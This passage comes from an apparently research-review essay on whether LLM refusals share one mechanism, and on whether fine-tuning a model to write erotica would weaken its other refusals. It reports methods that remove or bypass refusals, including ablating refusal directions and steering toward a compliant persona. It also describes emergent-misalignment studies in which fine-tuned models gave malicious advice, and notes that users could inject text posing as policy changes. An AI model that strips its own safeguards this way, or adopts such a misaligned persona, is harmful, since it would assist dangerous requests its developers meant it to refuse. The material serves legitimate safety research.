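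They conclude that the non-safety refusals involve further components, and this seems right. But it doesn't much help a developer who wants to remove refusals selectively, because the refusals that survived were mostly replies to unclear or impossible requests. Those for hate speech and crime disappeared along with those for inappropriate topics. Gemma also lost more than half of its non-safety refusals.

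A second experiment erased the directions for single sets, one at a time. In Gemma, ten of the 11 directions each overturned at most 4% of refusals. Joad and colleagues take this as poor transfer between categories, which would count against a shared mechanism. But the direction for hate speech overturned only 0.6% of refusals across the seven content-policy sets, which include hate speech. Since it barely affected its own category, its weak effect on the others is not good evidence that the categories are separate. In Qwen, three of the 11 directions overturned about half of the refusals or more, including refusals from other sets.

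They also report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets works broadly, overturning 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma, but their appendix assigns those figures to other selections of prompts. For even mixtures of the 11 sets, the appendix gives 35%, 38% and 46%, averaged over five random draws. These results are evidence for a common component, but its apparent size depends heavily on how researchers estimate it.

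### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the directions have in common. This is a second network that describes a model's activity using a few active features out of many thousands, where each feature tends to respond to something a person can name. For each prompt set, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones.

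They found a core of features common to all the sets, plus a tail of more specific ones. The core includes features for requests for harmful content, disinformation and breaches of policy. The tail includes features for malicious anonymous messages, stock tips and audio transcription. Each direction is therefore a different mix of mostly the same features, which would explain why they all have similar effects when strengthened.

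The overlap is probably smaller than the count suggests. Of the top 1,000 features for each set, between 878 and 893 appeared on all 11 lists. Yet *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that only about 91 features are active at once in a public feature set of this size for Gemma. A list of 1,000 may therefore contain many features that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and these could appear on every list by default. Some core features also have more than one meaning. One responded to requests for damaging public messages in one collection of prompts and to requests for unsupported media in another.

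### No set isolates sexual content

None of the 11 sets consists of requests for explicit content. The closest is "inappropriate topics", taken from *SORRY-Bench*, which has 15 classes of ten prompts each. These classes include explicit sexual writing, advice on adult matters, fake news, military uses and the promotion of religion. Joad and colleagues computed each direction from 32 prompts, so a sample spread evenly across the classes would contain about two requests for explicit writing. Other sexual requests are in the hate speech set, which includes obscene language, and the crime set, which includes sexual crimes.

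The similarity of 0.81 between inappropriate topics and crime is therefore almost no evidence about erotica specifically, because explicit writing could be close to the average of its set or far from it. The only evidence specific to erotica is anecdotal. When the researchers pushed a model along the direction from the over-refusal test, it answered a question about either theft or being hit by saying that it was not supposed to write sexually suggestive replies. A shared mechanism might explain why the language of one refusal appeared in another, but this is a single reply.

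### Where refusal is located

If refusal is one mechanism, researchers should be able to find it in the network. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied groups of parameters from safety-trained models into matching models without that training to see which groups transferred refusal. They tested two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, rather than the attention parts, which move information between tokens. In one pair, copying all the feed-forward parameters produced refusals to 61 of 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model had originally refused, while copying all the attention parameters produced 8. Copying the feed-forward parameters also produced refusals to 33 of 100 harmless requests, so it transferred unwanted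 refusals along with wanted ones. This happened much less in the other pair.

A stretch in the middle of the network produced more refusals than any other stretch of the same length, but on its own it produced only 13 of the 100 refusals. The contributions also did not add up. Copying six of the seven stretches gave 64 refusals, while copying all seven gave 61. Zong and colleagues describe refusal as localised, but these figures fit a mechanism that is more concentrated in the middle and still depends on much of the network.

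Other methods point to later stages. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) tested changes to single attention components during processing. The most effective change reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals and none of ten refusals of harmful requests, and the few reversals came from late in the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that strengthening the harm signal in a multilingual model once, partway through, briefly raised the chance of refusing, but the effect faded before it reached the output. Strengthening the signal again for every new token restored many refusals.

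These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. A model has to detect harm, commit to refusing and then write the refusal. The parameters that store what it learned may not be the place where a given step is easiest to disturb. The single-switch view is mainly about the second step, committing to refuse.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers the best evidence that this step is narrow. The study followed the model OLMo-3 through training. By the end of pretraining, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete, but the refusal direction had only a weak precursor, with a similarity of 0.155 to the final direction. Safety training built the refusal mechanism largely from scratch.

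Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of OLMo-3's internal activity between 42 pairs of matched requests. The more moral content the swap included, the more the model's judgements of right and wrong changed, but its refusals depended almost entirely on a single harm signal. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on whether a request registers as harmful, not on what kind of wrong it involves. This comes close to supporting the single-switch view, but it may not hold for other models, since refusals in Llama depended on broader moral content and the result for Qwen was unclear.

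### Can training separate what an intervention cannot?

Even if every refusal depends on one mechanism, removing refusals in one category need not remove them in others. Erasing a direction in the model's activations alters them in the same way whatever the request, but fine-tuning can change how the model responds to some requests and not others.

A toy model makes the difference clear. Let the tendency to refuse a request x be

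z(x) = g · [s₁(x) + s₂(x)] − t

where s₁ is the strength with which the model detects sexual content, s₂ the strength with which it detects malware, g a gain common to both, and t a threshold. The model refuses when z is above zero. Let g = 2 and t = 3, and let each kind of request set off its own detector at strength 4 and the other not at all. Both requests then have z = 5.

Setting the gain to zero lowers z to −3 for both requests, and all refusals stop. Setting only the sexual-content detector to zero also lowers z to −3 for the erotica request but leaves it at 5 for the malware request. Experiments that erase a shared direction resemble the first change, so they cannot show whether one category of refusal can be removed without the others.

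If a developer trains only on answers to erotica requests, a small training step of size η changes each quantity in proportion to its influence on z. The gain falls by 4η, the threshold rises by η, and the detector weakens by 2η. Together these changes lower z by about 21η for erotica and 17η for malware, so the malware refusal weakens about four-fifths as fast even though no training example mentioned malware. The single-switch view is therefore right that a shared mechanism makes spillover the natural result of careless training.

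If the developer adds retain data, with one malware refusal for every erotica answer, the two examples push the gain and the threshold in opposite directions by equal amounts. These pushes cancel, so only the detectors change. Refusal of erotica falls by 4η and refusal of malware rises by 4η. This separates the categories despite the shared switch, but refusal of erotica falls only about a fifth as fast as it did without the retain data.

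The toy model assumes that each category has its own detector, which may not be true of real models. Joad and colleagues found features with several meanings, which suggests some overlap, and a model may detect erotica partly through the same harm signal as malware. Similarities between directions are not enough to predict spillover in training, because they compare patterns of activity, while spillover depends on shared parameters. There is also some evidence of separate components. When Khindkar and Povarova weakened features tied to harmful requests in one model, its refusals to reveal its own instructions remained intact, though they tested at most 20 prompts of each kind.

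## The view that each category can be set separately

On another view, spillover comes from how developers train models, and better training could prevent it even if all refusals share a mechanism. The model would have to tell the categories apart, and its training would have to use that distinction.

### Existing models refuse by category

Models already refuse some categories of request far more than others, and companies differ in what they allow. *SORRY-Bench*, the collection Joad and colleagues took their inappropriate topics from, contains ten requests in each of 44 categories. In 2024 its developers gave all 440 requests to 56 models. GPT-4o answered 30% of them and Llama-3-70B 35%. The Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 models answered fewer than 10%, while eight models, including some from Mistral, answered more than half.

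If each company set a single switch to a different sensitivity, that could produce these totals, but a strict model should then refuse everything that a lenient model refuses, plus some more. Gemini-1.5-Flash doesn't fit this pattern well. It refused every request for legal advice, which most other models readily gave. Yet the Gemini 1.5 models answered about 7% of requests overall, presumably including some in categories that other models refuse more often than legal advice.

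OpenAI's models are a more relevant case because they treated two sex-related categories differently. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most requests for advice on adult topics. GPT-4o answered most of them but still refused all ten requests for explicit sexual writing. This matched OpenAI's Model Spec of May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. The Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all the requests for advice, on the grounds that it would be unethical to discuss such personal matters.

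So OpenAI changed its models' behaviour in one sexual category and kept it fixed in the neighbouring one. This is good evidence that a company can set the two separately when it trains a new model. It is weaker evidence that a company can do so by changing a finished model, since GPT-4o was not an older model with one refusal removed. Ten requests per category are also too few to detect a small spillover.

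*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) found that models rarely refuse to discuss sensitive but lawful writing. The study put 17 questions about each of 400 books to six models from six companies. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools and libraries, most often over sexual content, and the other half had no recorded complaints. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals. One question asked for a book's most controversial or explicit scenes. Even if all 30 refusals were replies to that question, the models refused it only about 1% of the time.

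The models gave warnings instead. Cautionary phrases such as "mature content" appeared 8 to 15 percentage points more often in replies about the books that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o was one of the six models, so a model can refuse to write explicit scenes and still discuss novels that contain them. Refusals tend to spread to similar requests, so this separation is an achievement of training. But the companies probably never wanted their models to refuse questions about library books, so the study shows that developers can keep a refusal from spreading, without showing that they can remove one.

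### Signals for particular categories

If developers can set categories separately, a model should have some internal signal for each category as well as a general signal for harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for such signals in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 11 categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts, matching every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. One adult-content pair, for example, matched a request for a pornographic screenplay with a request for a romantic drama.

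They computed a vector v for each category in much the same way as the refusal direction, and a general harm vector from pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

r = v − (v · g) g

Here g is the general harm vector scaled to length 1, and r is the residual, the part specific to the category. Because r is at right angles to g, any effect of adding r to the model's activity cannot come from adding general harm directly.

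They first asked each model whether a harmless request could cause harm, while adding one category's residual to the model's internal activity. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "yes" answers most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the remaining categories, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The 11 categories ranked in nearly the same order across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

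Next, they added the residuals while the models replied to harmless requests. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. Judging a request harmful and refusing it were also partly separate. In Qwen, the residual for hate and harassment raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of requests, while the residual for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5 points and made it refuse 7%.

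Explicit sexual content therefore seems to have a strong signal of its own, at least in two of the three models. This would help a developer who wants to weaken only refusals of erotica. But if malware has little signal of its own, refusals of malware requests may depend mostly on the general harm signal, and they would also weaken if training on erotica weakened that signal.

The signals also don't stay separate. Park and colleagues added each residual at one point in the network and measured the activity at a later point. Most residuals increased the general harm signal there more than random directions did. This resembles the toy model described earlier, in which separate detectors feed one shared refusal mechanism.

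These experiments have two limits. A pornographic screenplay differs from a romantic drama in its explicitness, so the adult-content residual may represent explicit sex rather than a kind of harm. That matters little to a developer who wants to permit explicit sex, provided the signal is distinct. The more serious limit is that Park and colleagues added signals to harmless requests and did not test whether removing one would stop refusals in a single category.

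Khindkar and Povarova did weaken signals, but the kinds of refusal they compared are much less alike. Weakening Gemma's harm-related features reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left its refusals to reveal its own instructions intact. Weakening the features tied to questions about its instructions reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

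The separation is clear but smaller than it looks from the percentages, because in the second case the model mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers and disclosed little more than before. When Khindkar and Povarova weakened the harm-related features near the end of the network, the model also became more likely to answer the questions about its instructions. The two kinds of refusal may therefore be easiest to separate before the model starts writing its reply.

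Son and colleagues compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They likewise found a signal specific to each kind, but it was much weaker than the signal common to both. A classifier based on the common signal beat chance by about 0.45, out of a maximum of 0.5, while one based on the specific signal beat it by about 0.11.

Reblitz-Richardson found a narrow harm signal behind refusal in OLMo-3, so the model has far more information about right and wrong than it uses to decide when to refuse. Removing its refusals hardly changed its moral judgements. The model may therefore already have the information needed to treat erotica and malware differently, and training would only have to connect that information to refusal.

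### Labelling refusals during training

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, tried to make that connection explicit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals in five categories, including safety, incomplete requests and tasks the model cannot do. Each refusal in the training data began with a marker naming its category, and each ordinary answer with a marker for answering. The model learned to produce a marker first and then, usually, a matching reply.

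A developer can then adjust the probability of each marker separately, making the model more or less likely to refuse in one category without retraining it. When Jain and colleagues blocked the markers one at a time, refusals fell in the chosen category and changed little in the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as a human being. Many of these asked for things like stock recommendations, which the model could also refuse as unsafe or as beyond its abilities, so blocking one marker often led it to use another. Separate control therefore depends on how well the model can sort requests into the categories.

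They also made the model refuse more often in two categories, raising its refusal rates from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%. Over-refusal on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones stayed at about 12%. In a model with one marker for every kind of refusal, a similar change raised over-refusal from 13% to 23%.

Another of their experiments shows that spillover can depend on the training data. They taught a model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know. Its refusal rate rose from about 0% to 15% on ordinary trivia questions and from about 40% to 50% in other categories. When they added an equal number of similar questions that the model should answer, neither rate rose.

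These results support the view that developers can prevent spillover by design. But the five categories are broad, and refusals to write erotica and refusals to write malware would probably both count as safety refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer could separate the two.

### Following a written policy

*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) points out that most safety training gives a model one policy for everybody, which is hard to change afterwards. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow whatever safety policy appears in their instructions, written in ordinary prose. A game studio's policy, for instance, might permit blood and fighting but forbid severed limbs. The operator can change what the model will write by editing the policy, without changing the model's parameters.

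Training has to teach the model to answer a request under one policy and refuse the same request under another. Zhang and colleagues first grouped a large set of prompts into eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violation. A policy can permit any combination of the eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. They worded each combination in ten ways, for a total of 2,560 policies.

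They then paired each training prompt with four policies. One permitted no risks at all, and another permitted every risk in the prompt along with others. The other two permitted only some of the prompt's risks or a set that didn't line up with them. For each pairing, they collected several replies from GPT-4o and from a version of it that rarely refused. A second model listed the risks in each reply and judged whether the reply addressed the request. Each reply then received an error score:

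e = 0.1a + 3d + n

Here a is the number of permitted kinds of risk in the reply, and d is the number of forbidden kinds. n is 1 if the reply fails to address the request and 0 otherwise. A forbidden risk is thus much worse than a refusal, and a refusal is worse than a helpful answer that contains only permitted risks.

One of their training examples concerns identity theft, under a policy that permits discussion of financial crime but not violations of privacy. A helpful answer contains both, so its error is 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. A refusal has an error of 1, so the model should prefer it. If the policy permitted both risks, the same answer would have an error of only 0.2, and the model should prefer to answer. The request and the replies are the same in both cases, so the model can only determine which reply is right from the policy.

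Zhang and colleagues built about 122,000 comparisons in this way. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies and then applied direct preference optimization to the comparisons.

To measure the result, they gave each reply a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a second score f, which is 1 if the reply obeys the policy and −1 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average of h × f across all replies. The table shows the calculation for three replies with invented helpfulness scores.

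| Reply | h | f | h × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, and the policy permits it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Helpful, but the policy forbids it | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average is zero, the same as for a model that refuses everything. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 also multiplies helpfulness by safety, but its safety score never falls below zero. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a reply that breaks the policy loses more points the more helpful it is.

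A cautious model and a careless one can still have the same average score. Suppose a policy permits two of three requests. A model that answers all three scores (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8) / 3, or about 0.27. A model that answers one permitted request and refuses the other two gets the same score, 0.8 / 3. For a developer worried about spillover, the share of helpful but forbidden replies therefore matters as much as the score.

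Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training policies to test the models on policies about unseen categories. In the table, "new" policies cover these three categories, and "familiar" policies cover the categories used in training. They used only the first stage of training for GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Score, familiar policies | Score, new policies | Helpful and permitted, new policies | Helpful but forbidden, new policies |
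|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, policy and five examples in its instructions | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, policy in its instructions | 0.275 | 0.212 | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after the first stage of training | 0.376 | 0.289 | 47.4% | 11.1% |

On the new policies, training doubled both Llama's score and its share of replies that were helpful and permitted. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to follow permissions in general and then apply that skill to sexual content. But forbidden replies also increased, from 3% to 8% of the total, partly because the trained model refuses less often. Among its helpful replies, the share that broke the policy rose only from 13% to 16%. In GPT-4o-mini, the same share rose from 7% to 19%, so its increase in answers was much less selective. Zhang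 and colleagues attribute such errors to stopping after the first stage of training, since the second stage reduced them considerably in Llama.

Putting a policy in the instructions without any of this training did not work well. Across all the test policies, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.281 with no policy, 0.251 with the policy in its instructions, and 0.222 with the policy and five examples. Llama improved a little with examples, but only up to about 15 of them. In one test, a policy for a public prosecutor's office allowed discussion of bias in the choice of victims, but the untrained Llama still refused. Both models date from 2024, and current models may follow a written policy better without special training.

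Zhang and colleagues also hired specialists to write five realistic policies with 40 prompts each, and a person judged the replies. The trained Llama gave helpful, permitted replies to 77% of the prompts and helpful but forbidden ones to 8%. It did worst on requests that mixed permitted and forbidden material, where the right reply fulfils only part of the request.

The model learned to set aside its refusals when a policy permits it, but standard safety tests showed no general loss of refusals. With an ordinary instruction and no special policy, the share of safe replies averaged 98.7% both before and after training.

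This arrangement makes safety depend on who controls the policy. Zhang and colleagues propose that the company providing the model review each policy and that ordinary users never be allowed to edit it. They acknowledge that a user might still slip in text that the model mistakes for a policy change. *PolicyAlign* (2026) avoids that risk by using a written policy only during training. A model given the policy teaches another model to follow it without being given the text. The rules are then stored in the second model's parameters, so changing them requires retraining.

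### Adding a refusal and lifting one

Many of these systems add refusals or build separate controls into the model as it learns to refuse. A developer who wants to lift a category has a harder task, because they start with a finished model that learned all its refusals together and has no such controls.

Category-wise steering, for example, pushes a model's internal activity towards safe replies in one category as it runs. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, computed separate adjustments for adult content, physical harm, and hate and violence. In a Llama 3 model, the adjustment for adult content reduced unsafe replies from 87.5% to zero, but also lowered the coherence score from 2.45 to 1.44. The other two adjustments also eliminated unsafe replies, but roughly halved helpfulness. These figures measure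 each adjustment only on its own category, not its effects on the others. They also show only that researchers can make a model safer in a category, with some loss in the quality of its writing.

In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled refusals much more precisely by leaving the original model unchanged. They trained a few small vectors for each of five restrictions: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. An operator switches on a restriction by placing its vectors before the user's request. With one restriction on, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99.8% of the requests it was meant to refuse and 4.3% of other requests. With three on, it refused all the targeted requests and 2% of the others. Written instructions produced only 77% of the intended refusals with one restriction and 52% with three.

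Even here, the restrictions worked together only after Peng and colleagues trained them in many combinations. When they trained each restriction alone and then combined them, one tended to override the rest. The model made only about half the intended refusals with two restrictions on and about a third with three.

The operator can easily lift one of these restrictions by leaving out its vectors, and the original model then behaves exactly as before, including in what it refuses. But this works because each restriction has its own parameters, unlike refusals from ordinary safety training. Peng and colleagues also chose requests that mainstream models answer by default, so their restriction on sex didn't involve the refusals of explicit content that a developer would want to lift.

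The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are a better answer to the objection, because their Llama model had already been through safety training. It refused by default, and they taught it to answer when a policy permitted it. Its existing refusals don't seem to have been an obstacle. It scored 0.408 on familiar policies and 0.293 on new ones, compared with 0.352 and 0.236 for a version of Llama that had learned only from example replies before the same training. The two starting models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that earlier safety training helps, but it counts against the idea that such training rules out selective control.

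Removing all refusals and then using a written policy to restore the right ones worked badly. Zhang and colleagues gave policies to the version of GPT-4o that rarely refused. On familiar policies, 24% of its replies gave help that the policy prohibited, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary GPT-4o. The altered model followed general instructions almost as well as before, so that ability was not enough to make it follow a safety policy.

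Selective control also took a lot of training. The 122,000 comparisons covered many categories and included examples of both when to answer and when to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to reduce the compute needed for fine-tuning, the score on familiar policies fell from 0.408 to 0.280. Training of this kind is closer to redoing a model's safety training than to removing one category from it. Erotica examples show the model only when to answer, so a developer who fine-tunes on them has to rely on retain data for examples of when to keep refusing.

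## The view that explicit training changes the character a model plays

A third view is that fine-tuning on erotica changes the model's persona, meaning the character it plays in its replies, as well as which requests it answers. Safety training has taught the model that a chat assistant declines requests for explicit scenes, so a reply that fulfils one seems to come from a different character. Fine-tuning on such replies moves the model towards that character, including its manners and values. If the character is also less scrupulous about malware, the model's refusals of malware requests weaken too.

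The idea starts from pretraining. A base model learns to continue text by nurses, novelists and con men, so it has to be able to imitate all of them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarises a theory called the Persona Selection Model, on which later training picks out one of these characters and refines it. The traits of that character then explain most of the model's behaviour. A comment under the blog post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* puts this in terms of probability. The model is something like a mixture of characters, and fine-tuning changes their shares roughly as Bayes' rule would:

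P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

P(c) is the share of character c before training, and D is the set of training examples. Each factor in the product is the chance that c would give reply yᵢ to request xᵢ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is a mixture of three characters, and a developer trains it on two explicit scenes.

| Character | Share before training | Chance of writing each scene | Chance of refusing malware | Share after two scenes |
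|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 98% | 1% | 99% | 0.6% |
| Broad-minded novelist | 1.5% | 90% | 95% | 74.5% |
| Reckless character | 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 24.8% |

The model refuses 98% of malware requests before training and 73% afterwards, although neither scene involved malware. More scenes would barely change this, because the novelist and the reckless character are equally likely to write them. Adding one example of refusing malware would bring the rate back to 93%, because the reckless character would hardly ever refuse. If the scenes are so cruel that the novelist would write each one only 45% of the time, the refusal rate falls to 44%.

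Real training needs far more than two examples and follows Bayes' rule only loosely. Still, the calculation shows that the persona view depends on how many of the characters who would write erotica would also help with malware. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking much the same question about any training task, namely what sort of person would be good at it and how that person would behave elsewhere.

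### Emergent misalignment

Most of the support for the persona view comes from an experiment on computer code. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

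One of the experimenters, commenting under *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, notes that models trained on insecure code for educational purposes did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment seen in other models. This fits the persona view well, because a teacher who shows students a flaw is a different sort of person from a programmer who slips one into a customer's software. An erotic story written for an adult who asked for it seems closer to the teaching case, since nobody is deceived.

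In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and trained GPT-4o on either correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers produced none. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

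To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of second network that Joad and colleagues used to study refusal. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they strengthened and weakened these features to see which ones affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several others among the ten most influential features concern sarcasm or fiction, and they describe none of the ten as sexual.

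Their explanation is that a bad character makes all the wrong answers in the training data more probable at once, so amplifying it is a quick way to reduce the loss. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this. It reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient.

The misalignment can also be reversed quickly. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous reply, and their overview gives 200 examples for full suppression. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the broad misalignment seems easier to reverse than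 the narrow habit of writing insecure code. That would suit a developer who wants a model to keep writing erotica and otherwise behave as before.

It is less clear whether mixing in good examples from the start prevents the problem. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but only at 75% in the code model. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement between studies to the standard test, whose results depend heavily on the length of its prompts.

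These findings apply only indirectly to refusals. Wang and colleagues scored answers to 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, for malicious, illegal or unethical content. A model's score on this test doesn't show whether it would refuse to write malware. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues also use the term "emergent misalignment" for models that are trained to stop refusing in one area and then lose refusals in other areas.

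Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Although it answered everything, it was not broadly misaligned. Its 7% misalignment score came from bad replies in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. When they fine-tuned this version on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't seem to require training that contradicts earlier safety training. This weakens the argument that material is dangerous to train on because the model was taught to avoid it, and what the material implies about the speaker may matter more.

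It is also uncertain whether the model takes on a new character or becomes less able to maintain the old one. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found features that had become less active in the misaligned models. Restoring some of them brought good behaviour back. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may instead damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes repeating the harmful training while holding the model's imitations of other characters fixed, to see whether the assistant still becomes misaligned.

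### Whether refusal depends on the character

A change of character can affect refusals only if the refusal mechanism depends on the character. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this in a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They computed the usual refusal direction and a second direction for a compliant character. To find the second, they compared the models' activity under instructions to be compliant and under the opposite instructions.

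Strengthening the compliant character reduced Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69% to 32%. Much of this drop came from incoherent replies rather than compliance. In Llama, 56% of the replies were incoherent and 42% were answers.

The compliant direction only partly reverses the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so a push of one unit along the compliant direction reduces activity along the refusal direction by less than a third of a unit. When Zhong and Li added the refusal signal back early in processing, Llama's refusals did not return, but adding it late restored up to 66% of them. They conclude that the model still detects that it should refuse, but the compliant character prevents it from acting on this.

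Their strongest evidence comes from adding the compliant direction and then removing it. This returned Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. The 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because they removed the direction at the same point where they had added it, which mostly undoes the change. Removing it slightly later is a better test, and the refusal rate still recovered to 86%.

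The experiment makes it plausible that a character can override refusals of every kind, but it is much weaker evidence about erotica. Zhong and Li tested a character defined by its compliance, so some loss of refusals was to be expected. They did not test a character who writes love scenes, and such a character need not be compliant about anything else.

### Swearing and toilet humour

No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment, which would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on explicit stories about adults and another on similar stories without the sex, then compare their characters and refusals. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a sexual category, but it is about making models refuse selectively, so it doesn't show what happens to a model that learns to write such material. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of writing that chat assistants avoid.

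The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a project that was originally going to begin with sexual content, because models are trained to avoid it but many people don't consider it immoral. However, many otherwise suitable models did not refuse sexual requests regularly enough. One of OpenAI's open models later looked more promising, but by then work had started on swearing, which the models avoided unless told directly to do it.

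The author had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions about Wikipedia topics, then had another model rewrite the answers to include frequent swearing but keep the same facts. The rewriting model and one other model then checked the new answers for faults other than swearing, and about 2,000 passed. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the original polite answers, then asked both copies the open-ended questions from the insecure-code study.

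The model trained on swearing became crude, less coherent and sometimes selfish, and an automatic judge rated many of its replies as badly misaligned. The author then read the 75 worst-rated replies and found that 10 were clearly malicious, 2 were selfish without malice, and the rest were mostly rude or odd. The model trained on polite answers produced no malicious replies. Even the swearing model's harmful replies reminded the author of an unpleasant person, whereas the models trained on insecure code had sounded like cartoon villains.

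Part of the problem was the judge, which gave low scores to replies that were harmless apart from the swearing. The author switched to a different judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias without removing it. A judge that marks down swearing may well mark down sexual content too, so its scores could make a model trained on erotica look more dangerous than it is. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* distinguishes a narrow habit that shows up where it doesn't belong from a change of character. A model trained on risky financial advice may offer such advice in answer to any vague question, which is a habit. Only hostility to people across unrelated subjects would suggest a new character. By that standard, most of the swearing was a habit, but the 10 malicious replies were evidence of more than a habit.

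*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes an even simpler experiment. Its author fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 correct and harmless answers that all involved excrement. One, for example, recommended manure for improving crops. The author then asked the model the eight questions from the insecure-code study, 200 times each. Harmful replies were rare but more frequent than from the original model. One expressed a wish to hack into government systems, and another encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas.

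After readers asked for a comparison, the author trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful replies. This is some evidence that the subject matter had an effect, but the comparison was not quite fair because the scatological training had changed the model considerably more. The loss fell from about 6 to near 1 for the scatological answers, and from about 3 to near 1 for the ordinary ones. A coauthor of the original study also pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce misalignment scores of 1% to 2%.

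Both experiments suggest that training a model to break a norm of polite speech can change its character, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. The changes seem milder than those from insecure code, and the new character fits the material. If erotica works the same way, the model will most likely flirt at the wrong moment and occasionally give a worse reply. But neither author measured refusals, and each tested one small model. Profanity and excrement are also poor matches for erotica in one respect, because the training answers brought up unwelcome material unprompted, whereas a model that writes an erotic story on request does what the user wants.

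### Training a model to play a role

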